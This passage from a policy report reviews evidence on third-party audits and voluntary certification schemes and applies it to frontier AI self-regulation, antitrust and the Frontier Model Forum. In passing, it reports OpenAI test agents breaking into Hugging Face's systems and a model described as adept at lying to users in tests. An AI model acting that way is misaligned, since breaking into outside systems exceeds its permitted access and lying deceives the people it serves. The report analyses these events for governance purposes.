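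The draft also contains slight evidence of a delayed effect. By 2009 and 2010, members' emissions had fallen about 20 per cent further since 2005 than non-members' had. A management system may well need a few years to change how a plant operates. But those were recession years, and the slump may have affected members differently because they were more likely to make basic chemicals.

Results for accidents were no better. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. The programme had shown favourable results on accidents before it had outside auditors, so there may have been less room for certification to improve them.

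One likely reason certification achieved so little is that the auditors were checking a process standard. Another is that the association had still never expelled a member for non-compliance, as Vidovic and colleagues note. The law had also come to demand much of what the programme required, from members and non-members alike.

The draft could not have detected one possible benefit of certification. Its sample includes only plants that stayed inside or outside the programme throughout, so that companies moving in and out would not affect the comparison. If certification drove the worst companies out, or kept them from joining, it would have reduced the adverse selection of the early years even if no plant changed its behaviour.

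### The Gujarat experiment

An audit can also fail because the auditor doesn't tell the truth. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested this with the pollution control board of Gujarat. The audits were part of state regulation, not a multi-stakeholder initiative, but the plants hired and paid their own auditors, as companies do in many voluntary schemes.

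Gujarat's High Court had introduced the audits in 1996 because ordinary inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. An auditor had to visit each plant in three seasons each year, take air and water samples, and send the results to the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to get a new licence every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report.

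Almost nobody trusted the reports. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors presumably weren't taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the requirement scrapped because the regulator wasn't following up on the reports.

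The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that fell under the audit requirement. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked 20 per cent of the auditor's readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
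4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, Duflo and her co-authors took the gap between the auditor's reading and the recheck for each pollutant, in standard deviations:

*gap = (auditor's reading − recheck reading) / standard deviation of the rechecks*

They averaged the gaps for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. A score of 0 means the auditor's readings matched the rechecks overall, and a negative score means the auditor reported too little pollution. Because the gaps keep their sign, errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at the first year's 45,000.

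Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The auditors there did not expect this, so the readings show how they behaved when they thought no one would check their work.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
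| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks that auditors knew about | None | 20 per cent of readings |
| Particulate readings reported just below the limit | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | About 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

The ordinary reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a dangerous air pollutant. Rechecks showed that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19 per cent of the rechecks fell in that range.

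The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors working under the reform still reported more particulate readings just below the limit than the rechecks found.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the reformed rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest or more competent auditors.

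### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at 408 of the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

The cuts in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave plants slightly above it less to fear from an honest report. The estimated average cut also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the ordinary system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate, to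 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine, because those plants had bad records and their other samples were also far above average.

Honest reports had an effect partly because the regulator had real power. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about 10 per cent of the plants in the sample. A voluntary body can't do that. The closest it can come is withdrawing a certificate that customers insist on, and that threat may be serious or trivial.

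The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that the pay incentive mattered. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, and nothing similar happened at the other plants. But everyone in the reformed group got the incentive at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

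There are also good reasons to think the parts need one another. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses which auditor to use, auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. Rechecks alone leave the same problem. If auditors are paid more but their work isn't rechecked, they can keep the extra money and still sell favourable reports.

### What makes factory auditors report violations

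The clothing and electronics industries rely on a different kind of audit, in which a brand has its suppliers' factories inspected against a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They counted violations in areas such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire exits. They compared audits of the same factory with one another so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the results.

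Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8 per cent fewer when the supplier or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams. Teams with more experience or more in-house training reported more, although the gains from experience tapered off. Neither auditors' graduate degrees nor, surprisingly, unannounced visits made a significant difference.

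These are reported violations, and no one rechecked the factories. A team that reports more violations than another has probably found more, but the study can't show which report was more accurate. Teams also reported almost three fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first, and this result has the same problem. The factory may have improved, or its managers may have learned what auditors look for.

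An 8 per cent difference is small compared with what happened in Gujarat, although the studies measured different outcomes, so the figures aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that the buyers in this study nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that had to pay for its audit could not necessarily replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat could. This suggests that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, but neither study tested the two separately.

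Auditors can grant even a respected certificate and miss the danger it is meant to prevent. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to the SA 8000 labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Short and colleagues note that these exits and windows clearly violated the standard.

### Palm oil in Indonesia and timber in Mexico

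The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which brings growers and buyers together with NGOs, certified around 20 per cent of the world's palm oil in 2017. Its standard prohibited clearing primary forest after 2005 and using fire to clear land. It also protected areas of high conservation value and strips of land along rivers.

*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) compared certified and uncertified plantations, using data covering about 188,000 square kilometres. It measured tree loss and fires from satellite records, so the outcomes did not depend on reports from growers or auditors. Certification reduced deforestation by about 30 per cent relative to similar uncertified plantations, according to UC Santa Barbara's announcement of the study. Certification had no effect on fires or on the clearing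 of peatland, which stores large amounts of carbon.

This is one of the better results for any certificate, but it applied to little forest because companies had mostly certified older plantations where most of the trees were already gone. The problem is roughly the opposite of adverse selection, since a scheme with real requirements attracts the companies that find them easiest to meet. In both cases, the companies that most need to change may not. Carlson and colleagues conclude that many more growers would have to join before certification could greatly reduce the total area of forest lost.

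They also call for a strict ban on developing peatland and for routine monitoring of forest loss, including on RSPO members' uncertified plantations. Monitoring those plantations would make it harder for a company to certify its old plantations while it clears forest elsewhere. According to Mongabay's *Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017), Carlson told reporters that buyers shouldn't abandon the scheme, but that the standard as written was not enough for companies that had promised zero deforestation.

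*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no evidence that Forest Stewardship Council certificates reduced deforestation in Mexico, despite the council's outcome standard and equal votes. The study followed individual forest management units over time and matched certified units to similar uncertified ones, using data on permits, geography and local economic conditions.

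One possible explanation is that the owners of certified forests already made a living from timber and had no plans to clear the land, so there was no clearing for certification to prevent. Certification could still have improved logging methods or working conditions, which a measure of deforestation would miss. But the result is a reason not to judge a scheme by its governance, since fair votes may give a body a better claim to make rules without making its certificates more effective.

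### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is a process standard, but some of the better studies still found that it reduced pollution. The first studies were favourable but unreliable. One surveyed only certified companies and had no comparison group. Others asked managers whether certification had helped, though those managers had probably made the decision to seek it. Vidovic and colleagues consider two later studies the most systematic, Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) and a study by Michael Toffel (2006). Both compared certified and uncertified facilities over time, using different methods, and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more. This suggests that outside audits can help even when nobody publishes the results. However, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) found that a certificate showed outsiders that a company was working on its management system but was not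 associated with lower emissions.

The audits in Responsible Care followed the ISO 14001 model but did not have the same effect, possibly because ISO 14001 was optional. Managers who volunteer for it may already intend to cut pollution. Either the system helps them do so, or they would have made the cuts anyway and the certificate is wrongly credited. Responsible Care required every member to be certified, so it is a better guide to what happens when an association makes audits compulsory.

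### Human rights and the Bangladesh Accord

Most of the evidence so far concerns pollution and forests, which outsiders can measure. Working conditions and human rights are harder to measure. MSI Integrity, a human rights organisation, spent a decade researching multi-stakeholder initiatives in this area and compared how 40 initiatives were designed and governed. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), it concluded that they are not effective tools for holding companies accountable for abuses, protecting people's rights or giving victims a remedy. It still thought them useful for learning, dialogue and building trust.

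The method behind this verdict lets a reviewer establish from an initiative's rules that workers have no seat on the board or that victims have nowhere to complain. Finding out whether conditions would have been worse without the initiative requires a comparison like those in Gujarat or Indonesia. Protecting rights is also a much higher standard than reducing harm. A scheme that cut abuses by 30 per cent would be worth having but would still leave most victims unprotected. The verdict is therefore a good reason not to treat these bodies as a substitute for law, but a weaker reason to think they achieve nothing.

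After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,100 factory workers, global retailers came under intense pressure and signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement with trade unions. They committed hundreds of millions of dollars to fire safety and structural repairs at their suppliers' factories.

The Accord imposed duties on brands as well as factories. An ordinary certificate usually puts the burden on the factory, which has to pass the audit and pay for improvements. Brands joined the Accord voluntarily, but once they had joined, the unions could take them to arbitration for breaking their duties. The unions did so against two brands, and both cases ended in settlements.

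The Accord's effect on factory safety, compared with that of ordinary audits alone, is harder to estimate. The disaster also brought attention from governments, buyers and the press, and nobody assigned factories to the Accord at random, so the evidence for its effects is of a different kind from the Gujarat results. The Accord's design addresses several of MSI Integrity's complaints, but it is an unusual case because the brands signed only after more than a thousand people had died.

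### Which features seem to matter

The best-supported feature of audit design is that the audited company does not choose its auditor. Gujarat had qualified auditors, licences, rotation and penalties for false reports, but auditors still falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. They became far more honest once plants could no longer pick them or set their fees. A voluntary scheme that accredits auditors and then lets each member hire one from the list would have much the same weakness as the old Gujarat system.

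Checking auditors' work also seems to help. Duflo and colleagues found that accuracy jumped when auditors' pay depended on it, but they also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate under the ordinary system after a surprise recheck at one of their plants. The satellite data on palm oil suggest a cheaper check for outcomes visible from a distance, because anyone with the images can compare them with a certificate.

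A bad report must also have consequences for the company. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat had the most to fear from one and cut pollution the most. Responsible Care had auditors but no record of expelling members for non-compliance, and its results were poor. The Accord had the strongest enforcement, because a brand that broke its promises could face arbitration.

The evidence is less clear on whether outcome standards work better than process standards. The contrast between palm oil and Responsible Care suggests that they do. But the palm oil standard also banned the use of fire to clear land and had no measurable effect on fires, and the Forest Stewardship Council's outcome standard did not reduce deforestation in Mexico. ISO 14001, a process standard with no emission limits, did well in two careful studies. Outcome standards are easier to check, which is a good reason to prefer them where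 they exist, but they don't always work.

None of the Gujarat changes was especially expensive. The new fee was about $900 per audit, a little under twice what plants had been paying, and the rechecks were an additional cost. Deciding who holds the money and assigns the auditors is harder. The researchers did both in Gujarat, with the regulator's backing, but the members of a voluntary body would have to agree to stop choosing their own auditors.

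## Why would competing companies hold one another to a standard?

Companies give up some control when they accept rules that their rivals help enforce, or auditors they can't choose. Their main reasons to do so are that membership can bring benefits outsiders don't get, and that an accident at one company can damage the whole industry. American nuclear utilities built a strict system of mutual inspection largely for the second reason, but they hardly competed with one another. Frontier AI developers do compete, and several have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if rivals do. Antitrust law also limits how far they can agree to slow down.

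### What breaking a rule is worth

Suppose a safety rule delays a developer's next model, and the delay costs the company 10. If it breaks the rule and someone finds out, it pays a penalty of 30. A company that looks only at money will compare the cost of the delay with the expected penalty:

*expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty*

At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 30 = 6. Following the rule costs 10, so the company saves 4 on average by breaking it. Following the rule is cheaper only when the chance of detection is above 10/30, or one in three.

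A body that wants compliance can therefore raise the penalty (to more than 50, if detection stays at 20 per cent) or catch more breaches. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a way to catch more. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he expects voluntary standards to work better with evaluators in place.

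The example so far assumes that the company is already a member. A voluntary body can't penalise a company that never joins, so penalties on their own are a reason to stay out. Something has to make membership worth having. Suppose members get a benefit, such as customers who buy only from them, and that the body expels any member it catches, which then loses the benefit as well as the 30. With detection at 20 per cent, the average results are:

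| Benefit of membership | Stay out | Join and follow the rule | Join and break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| 15 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 25 | 0 | 15 | 14 |

With no benefit, nobody joins. With a benefit of 15, companies join and cheat. Only above 20 do they join and comply.

This depends on expelling offenders. If the body collects the penalty but lets offenders stay, breaking the rule leaves a member 4 better off than complying, however valuable membership is. If it can expel members but not fine them, the benefit of membership has to exceed 50 for complying to be the better choice. On this reasoning, it is unsurprising that Responsible Care, which had no record of expelling members for non-compliance, had disappointing results.

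### Voluntary programmes as clubs

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski developed this idea into a general theory in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). They treat a voluntary programme as a club in the economist's sense. A club provides a benefit that members can share without using it up, but that outsiders can be denied, like an uncrowded swimming pool. The main benefit of a voluntary programme is its good name. Customers, regulators and neighbours treat members better, and in return members do more for the public than the law requires.

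Such a club has to attract members and stop them from benefiting from its reputation without meeting its standard. These aims can conflict, because a demanding standard makes the reputation more valuable but also makes joining more expensive. Prakash and Potoski classify enforcement by its "swords". A strong sword combines outside audits, publication of the results and sanctions. A medium sword has audits and publication, and a weak sword has only audits. A club with no sword is open to adverse selection.

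The theory helps identify what a programme has to offer as well as what it has to enforce, but it is less useful for predicting how much enforcement is enough. For example, the theorists classify ISO 14001 as having a "weak sword", meaning weak enforcement, yet it did well in their own study. The theory also applies only if outsiders recognise the programme's name and care about it.

For AI companies, the benefit of membership could be access to technology. Aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that Project Glasswing, a consortium Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, gives its members exclusive access to a powerful model. That access is valuable to members, but this kind of arrangement attracts antitrust complaints because companies outside the consortium can't get the model.

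### When one company's accident hurts the others

The public often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one can damage the reputation of all. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Michael Barnett and Andrew King, 2008) found that when one company in the American chemical industry had an accident, the share prices of others fell too. This effect shrank after the industry created Responsible Care.

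Shared reputation therefore gives companies a reason to police one another, even if customers don't reward good behaviour. But this does not necessarily make them safer. King's earlier study with Lenox found no reduction in pollution from the programme, so it may have reassured investors without making the plants cleaner. The memory of Bhopal was also fading during those years, which could partly explain why the spillover was smaller.

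AI developers seem to feel some of this pressure. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the company, cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing for the sale would list a backlash against AI as a risk.

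Companies also have reputations of their own. In a second essay, which thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and thezvi points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered. Still, it suggests a limit to the theory of shared reputation. If outsiders can tell companies apart, a careful company gains by being visibly better than its rivals and has less reason to help them improve.

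### The nuclear utilities

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the strongest example of an industry that polices itself because of shared reputation. American utilities founded it in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident happened at one utility, but it threatened the future of nuclear power at all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. He describes a system with several parts that reinforce one another:

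- **Peer review.** Teams that include experienced staff from other utilities visit each plant regularly, watch people at work and write a detailed report.
- **Ratings.** INPO rates each plant and shows the ratings to the assembled chief executives behind closed doors. An executive with a bad plant has to sit among peers who know it.
- **Insurance.** The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
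- **A regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a utility or shut down its plant.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the top executives left. Peer pressure had done little until the regulator acted, but INPO's inside knowledge then helped bring about a change of management that the shutdown alone might not have achieved.

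American reactors ran more reliably in the years after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, and every nuclear utility belonged to the institute, so there are no non-members for comparison.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The most obvious difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers is competition. In INPO's early years, most American utilities had a monopoly in their own territory, and state commissions set prices that usually allowed them to recover reasonable costs. A utility could spend more on safety without losing customers to another, and could teach its neighbour how to run a reactor without giving up a commercial advantage. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called competition between developers of large language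 models "pretty ferocious", as Casper reported in *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A developer can lose customers if it is delayed by a few months, and a detailed account of how it trains a model safely may also help a rival train a better one.

Competition doesn't necessarily rule out such a system. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety at those reactors did not deteriorate after the sale and improved on some measures. But power companies, unlike AI companies, can't win customers by being the first to invent a better product. A reactor that runs safely also tends to run for more of the year, so the new owners' commercial interests largely favored safety.

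Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, cited airlines as a precedent for companies helping one another with safety, according to a Bloomberg report in Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Airlines are a better comparison in one respect, because they compete for passengers. But governments regulate airline safety too, so neither industry shows what companies would do for one another without a regulator.

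The AI industry's peer reviews are also less developed. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding contract to stress-test each other's models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The contract would cover only models already on sale, tested through the same kind of remote access that customers use. An INPO team works inside the plant. The equivalent would be Anthropic's engineers watching OpenAI train a model, which is hard to imagine because the two companies compete over how to train models. Independent evaluators such as Amodei's are a more plausible substitute, because they can see secrets without being able to use them in a product.

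### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition affects developers' own safety policies. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

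Anthropic had gone further than most companies by promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, though its policy made an exception in case rivals acted recklessly. It removed the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

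There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a rival has already released a dangerous system, a careful developer that holds back loses business and does little to make the world safer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), by Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. But under such clauses, each company becomes only as careful as it believes the others are. One relaxation can justify the next, and a company under commercial pressure will probably be quick to believe that its rivals are being careless.

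A small change to the worked example shows this. Part of what a developer loses by delaying comes from rivals who don't wait. Suppose it loses 10 if they go ahead but only 4 if they wait too. The expected penalty for breaking the rule is still 6. A developer that expects its rivals to break the rule will break it too, because 6 is less than 10. One that expects them to comply will also comply, because 6 is more than 4. Both outcomes are stable, so the companies may end up in the worse one merely because they don't trust one another.

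On this view, verification can achieve a lot without larger penalties. Anthropic seems to see its situation this way. According to Felstead, the company said in mid-2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Some companies may want to race even if they know that their rivals would stop. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player race model built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the technology, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. In one outcome, both would like to pause but fear that the other won't. In another, both prefer to race. In a third, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the opportunity to catch up. Verification solves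 only the problem of mistrust, so it gives no reason to pause to a company that would rather race.

Developers sometimes delay or cancel models on their own. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model Fladgate describes as adept at lying to users in tests. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that month that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. The OpenAI case partly supports him, but because customers don't want a model that lies to them, it doesn't show what a company would do about a danger that falls mainly on other people.

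### What competitors may agree on

Any agreement to wait for one another has to comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be promising not to develop or release products.

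The risk varies greatly with the design. Felstead goes through several versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others building similar models pause. Two guides for companies, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, cover other forms of cooperation.

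| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself to delay | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers exchange technical data on threats, vulnerabilities and defences | Low, if they leave out prices, output and plans |
| Developers fund safety research together but set their own timetables | Fairly low; the rule of reason probably applies |
| Each developer signs separately with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
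| Developers sign an agreement to pause together | High, possibly illegal *per se* |
| A law requires all of them to stop at a set threshold | Largely removed, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would make buildings and other works dangerous. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

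He also points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors, help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. This is a serious problem for a body designed like the worked example, because better detection and larger penalties make members more likely to comply but also make the arrangement look more like a cartel.

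### The request for a waiver

In September 2026, Amodei asked for government permission. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chair Ferguson replied within days that he was suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said this was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

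Lehane said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about it. He and Amodei may have had different things in mind, though their statements seem to contradict each other directly. Conversations about vulnerabilities and defences are probably already lawful, but Amodei's essay also proposes limits on the rate of progress, which is much closer to an agreement on output. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

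Officials of both parties have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thought genuine cooperation on safety didn't need one. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any developer with a concern. On 17 September he said nobody had asked to meet, according to Perfil. He was considering whether to update a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share information about cyber threats.

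Guidance of this kind would help fill a gap. According to aicentral, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. They did open a public inquiry in February, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, welcomed as timely. Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many of those wanted guidance instead. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

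But guidance only describes what the agencies intend to do. It doesn't stop private lawsuits, though judges may find it persuasive. On 18 September, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's AI company is now called. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) says the complaint alleges an agreement to slow AI development and cites Amodei's essay and other executives' public support for it. Publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from signing a contract, so the claim may well fail. Even so, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous about much more modest forms of cooperation.

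### How a standard can shut out small companies

A safety standard can keep out competitors even if nobody intends it to, because part of the cost of an audit is the same for every company. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. Townhall makes this argument against mandatory audits and argues for legal liability instead, which grows with the harm a product does.

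Some of the amounts are large. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, another hostile opinion piece, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A smaller company would presumably need to spend less, but nobody has shown how much less. A rule could protect most start-ups by exempting companies below a certain size, but a company would then face the full cost just as it became big enough to challenge the leaders.

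Critics also suspect that the leading developers want this result. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies were then discussing a joint standards authority. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to these companies writing them. Both he and the companies have a commercial interest in who writes the rules. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the companies' approach as a familiar strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden that becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else.

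This suspicion is hard to test from the proposals alone. Amodei wants regulation to cover developers that refuse to cooperate. A cartel would want that too, because outsiders who keep expanding take its customers, but a sincere safety rule also needs it, because outsiders who ignore the rule can still cause an accident. Some of the evidence favours Anthropic. It committed to embedded evaluators before any law required them, and in his second essay, which thezvi quotes at length, Amodei opposed any weakening of existing liability for harm. This partly answers Townhall's complaint that his first essay had ignored liability.

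The details of a standard probably matter more than the motives behind it. As aicentral notes, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether and when a rival's model can pass it. A standards body could reduce this problem by admitting any company that meets the standard, charging fees in proportion to revenue and giving smaller developers a vote on the tests. However, open admission makes membership less valuable if the benefit comes from having something competitors lack. Exclusive access to a powerful model, for example, would lose its value if every developer had it, whereas a safety label would keep its value even if every developer had earned it.

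## What do frontier AI developers share through their forums?

Six American developers exchange jailbreaks, threat intelligence and warnings about dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that is mainly a learning platform (level 1). The developers say this has made their models safer, but they have published no figures that would let outsiders check. The older Partnership on AI includes civil society groups, one of which left because it saw no effect on the companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wasn't a member of the Forum, and the warnings OpenAI describes went directly from one company to another.

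### A forum of six companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's executive director named the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). They did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. According to its *Our mission* page, it is funded by member fees and does not lobby. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each member company and none from outside. Most of them work in policy or public affairs. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is very little for a body whose members include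 some of the world's richest companies.

Joining the Frontier Model Forum is harder than joining the UN Global Compact. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have a safety review that could delay or stop a release. It also has to fund the Forum for at least three years.

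These criteria probably make adverse selection less of a problem than it was in Responsible Care. But they also exclude careless developers, which may have the most to learn. The criteria don't mention outside audits or penalties for members that later stop meeting them.

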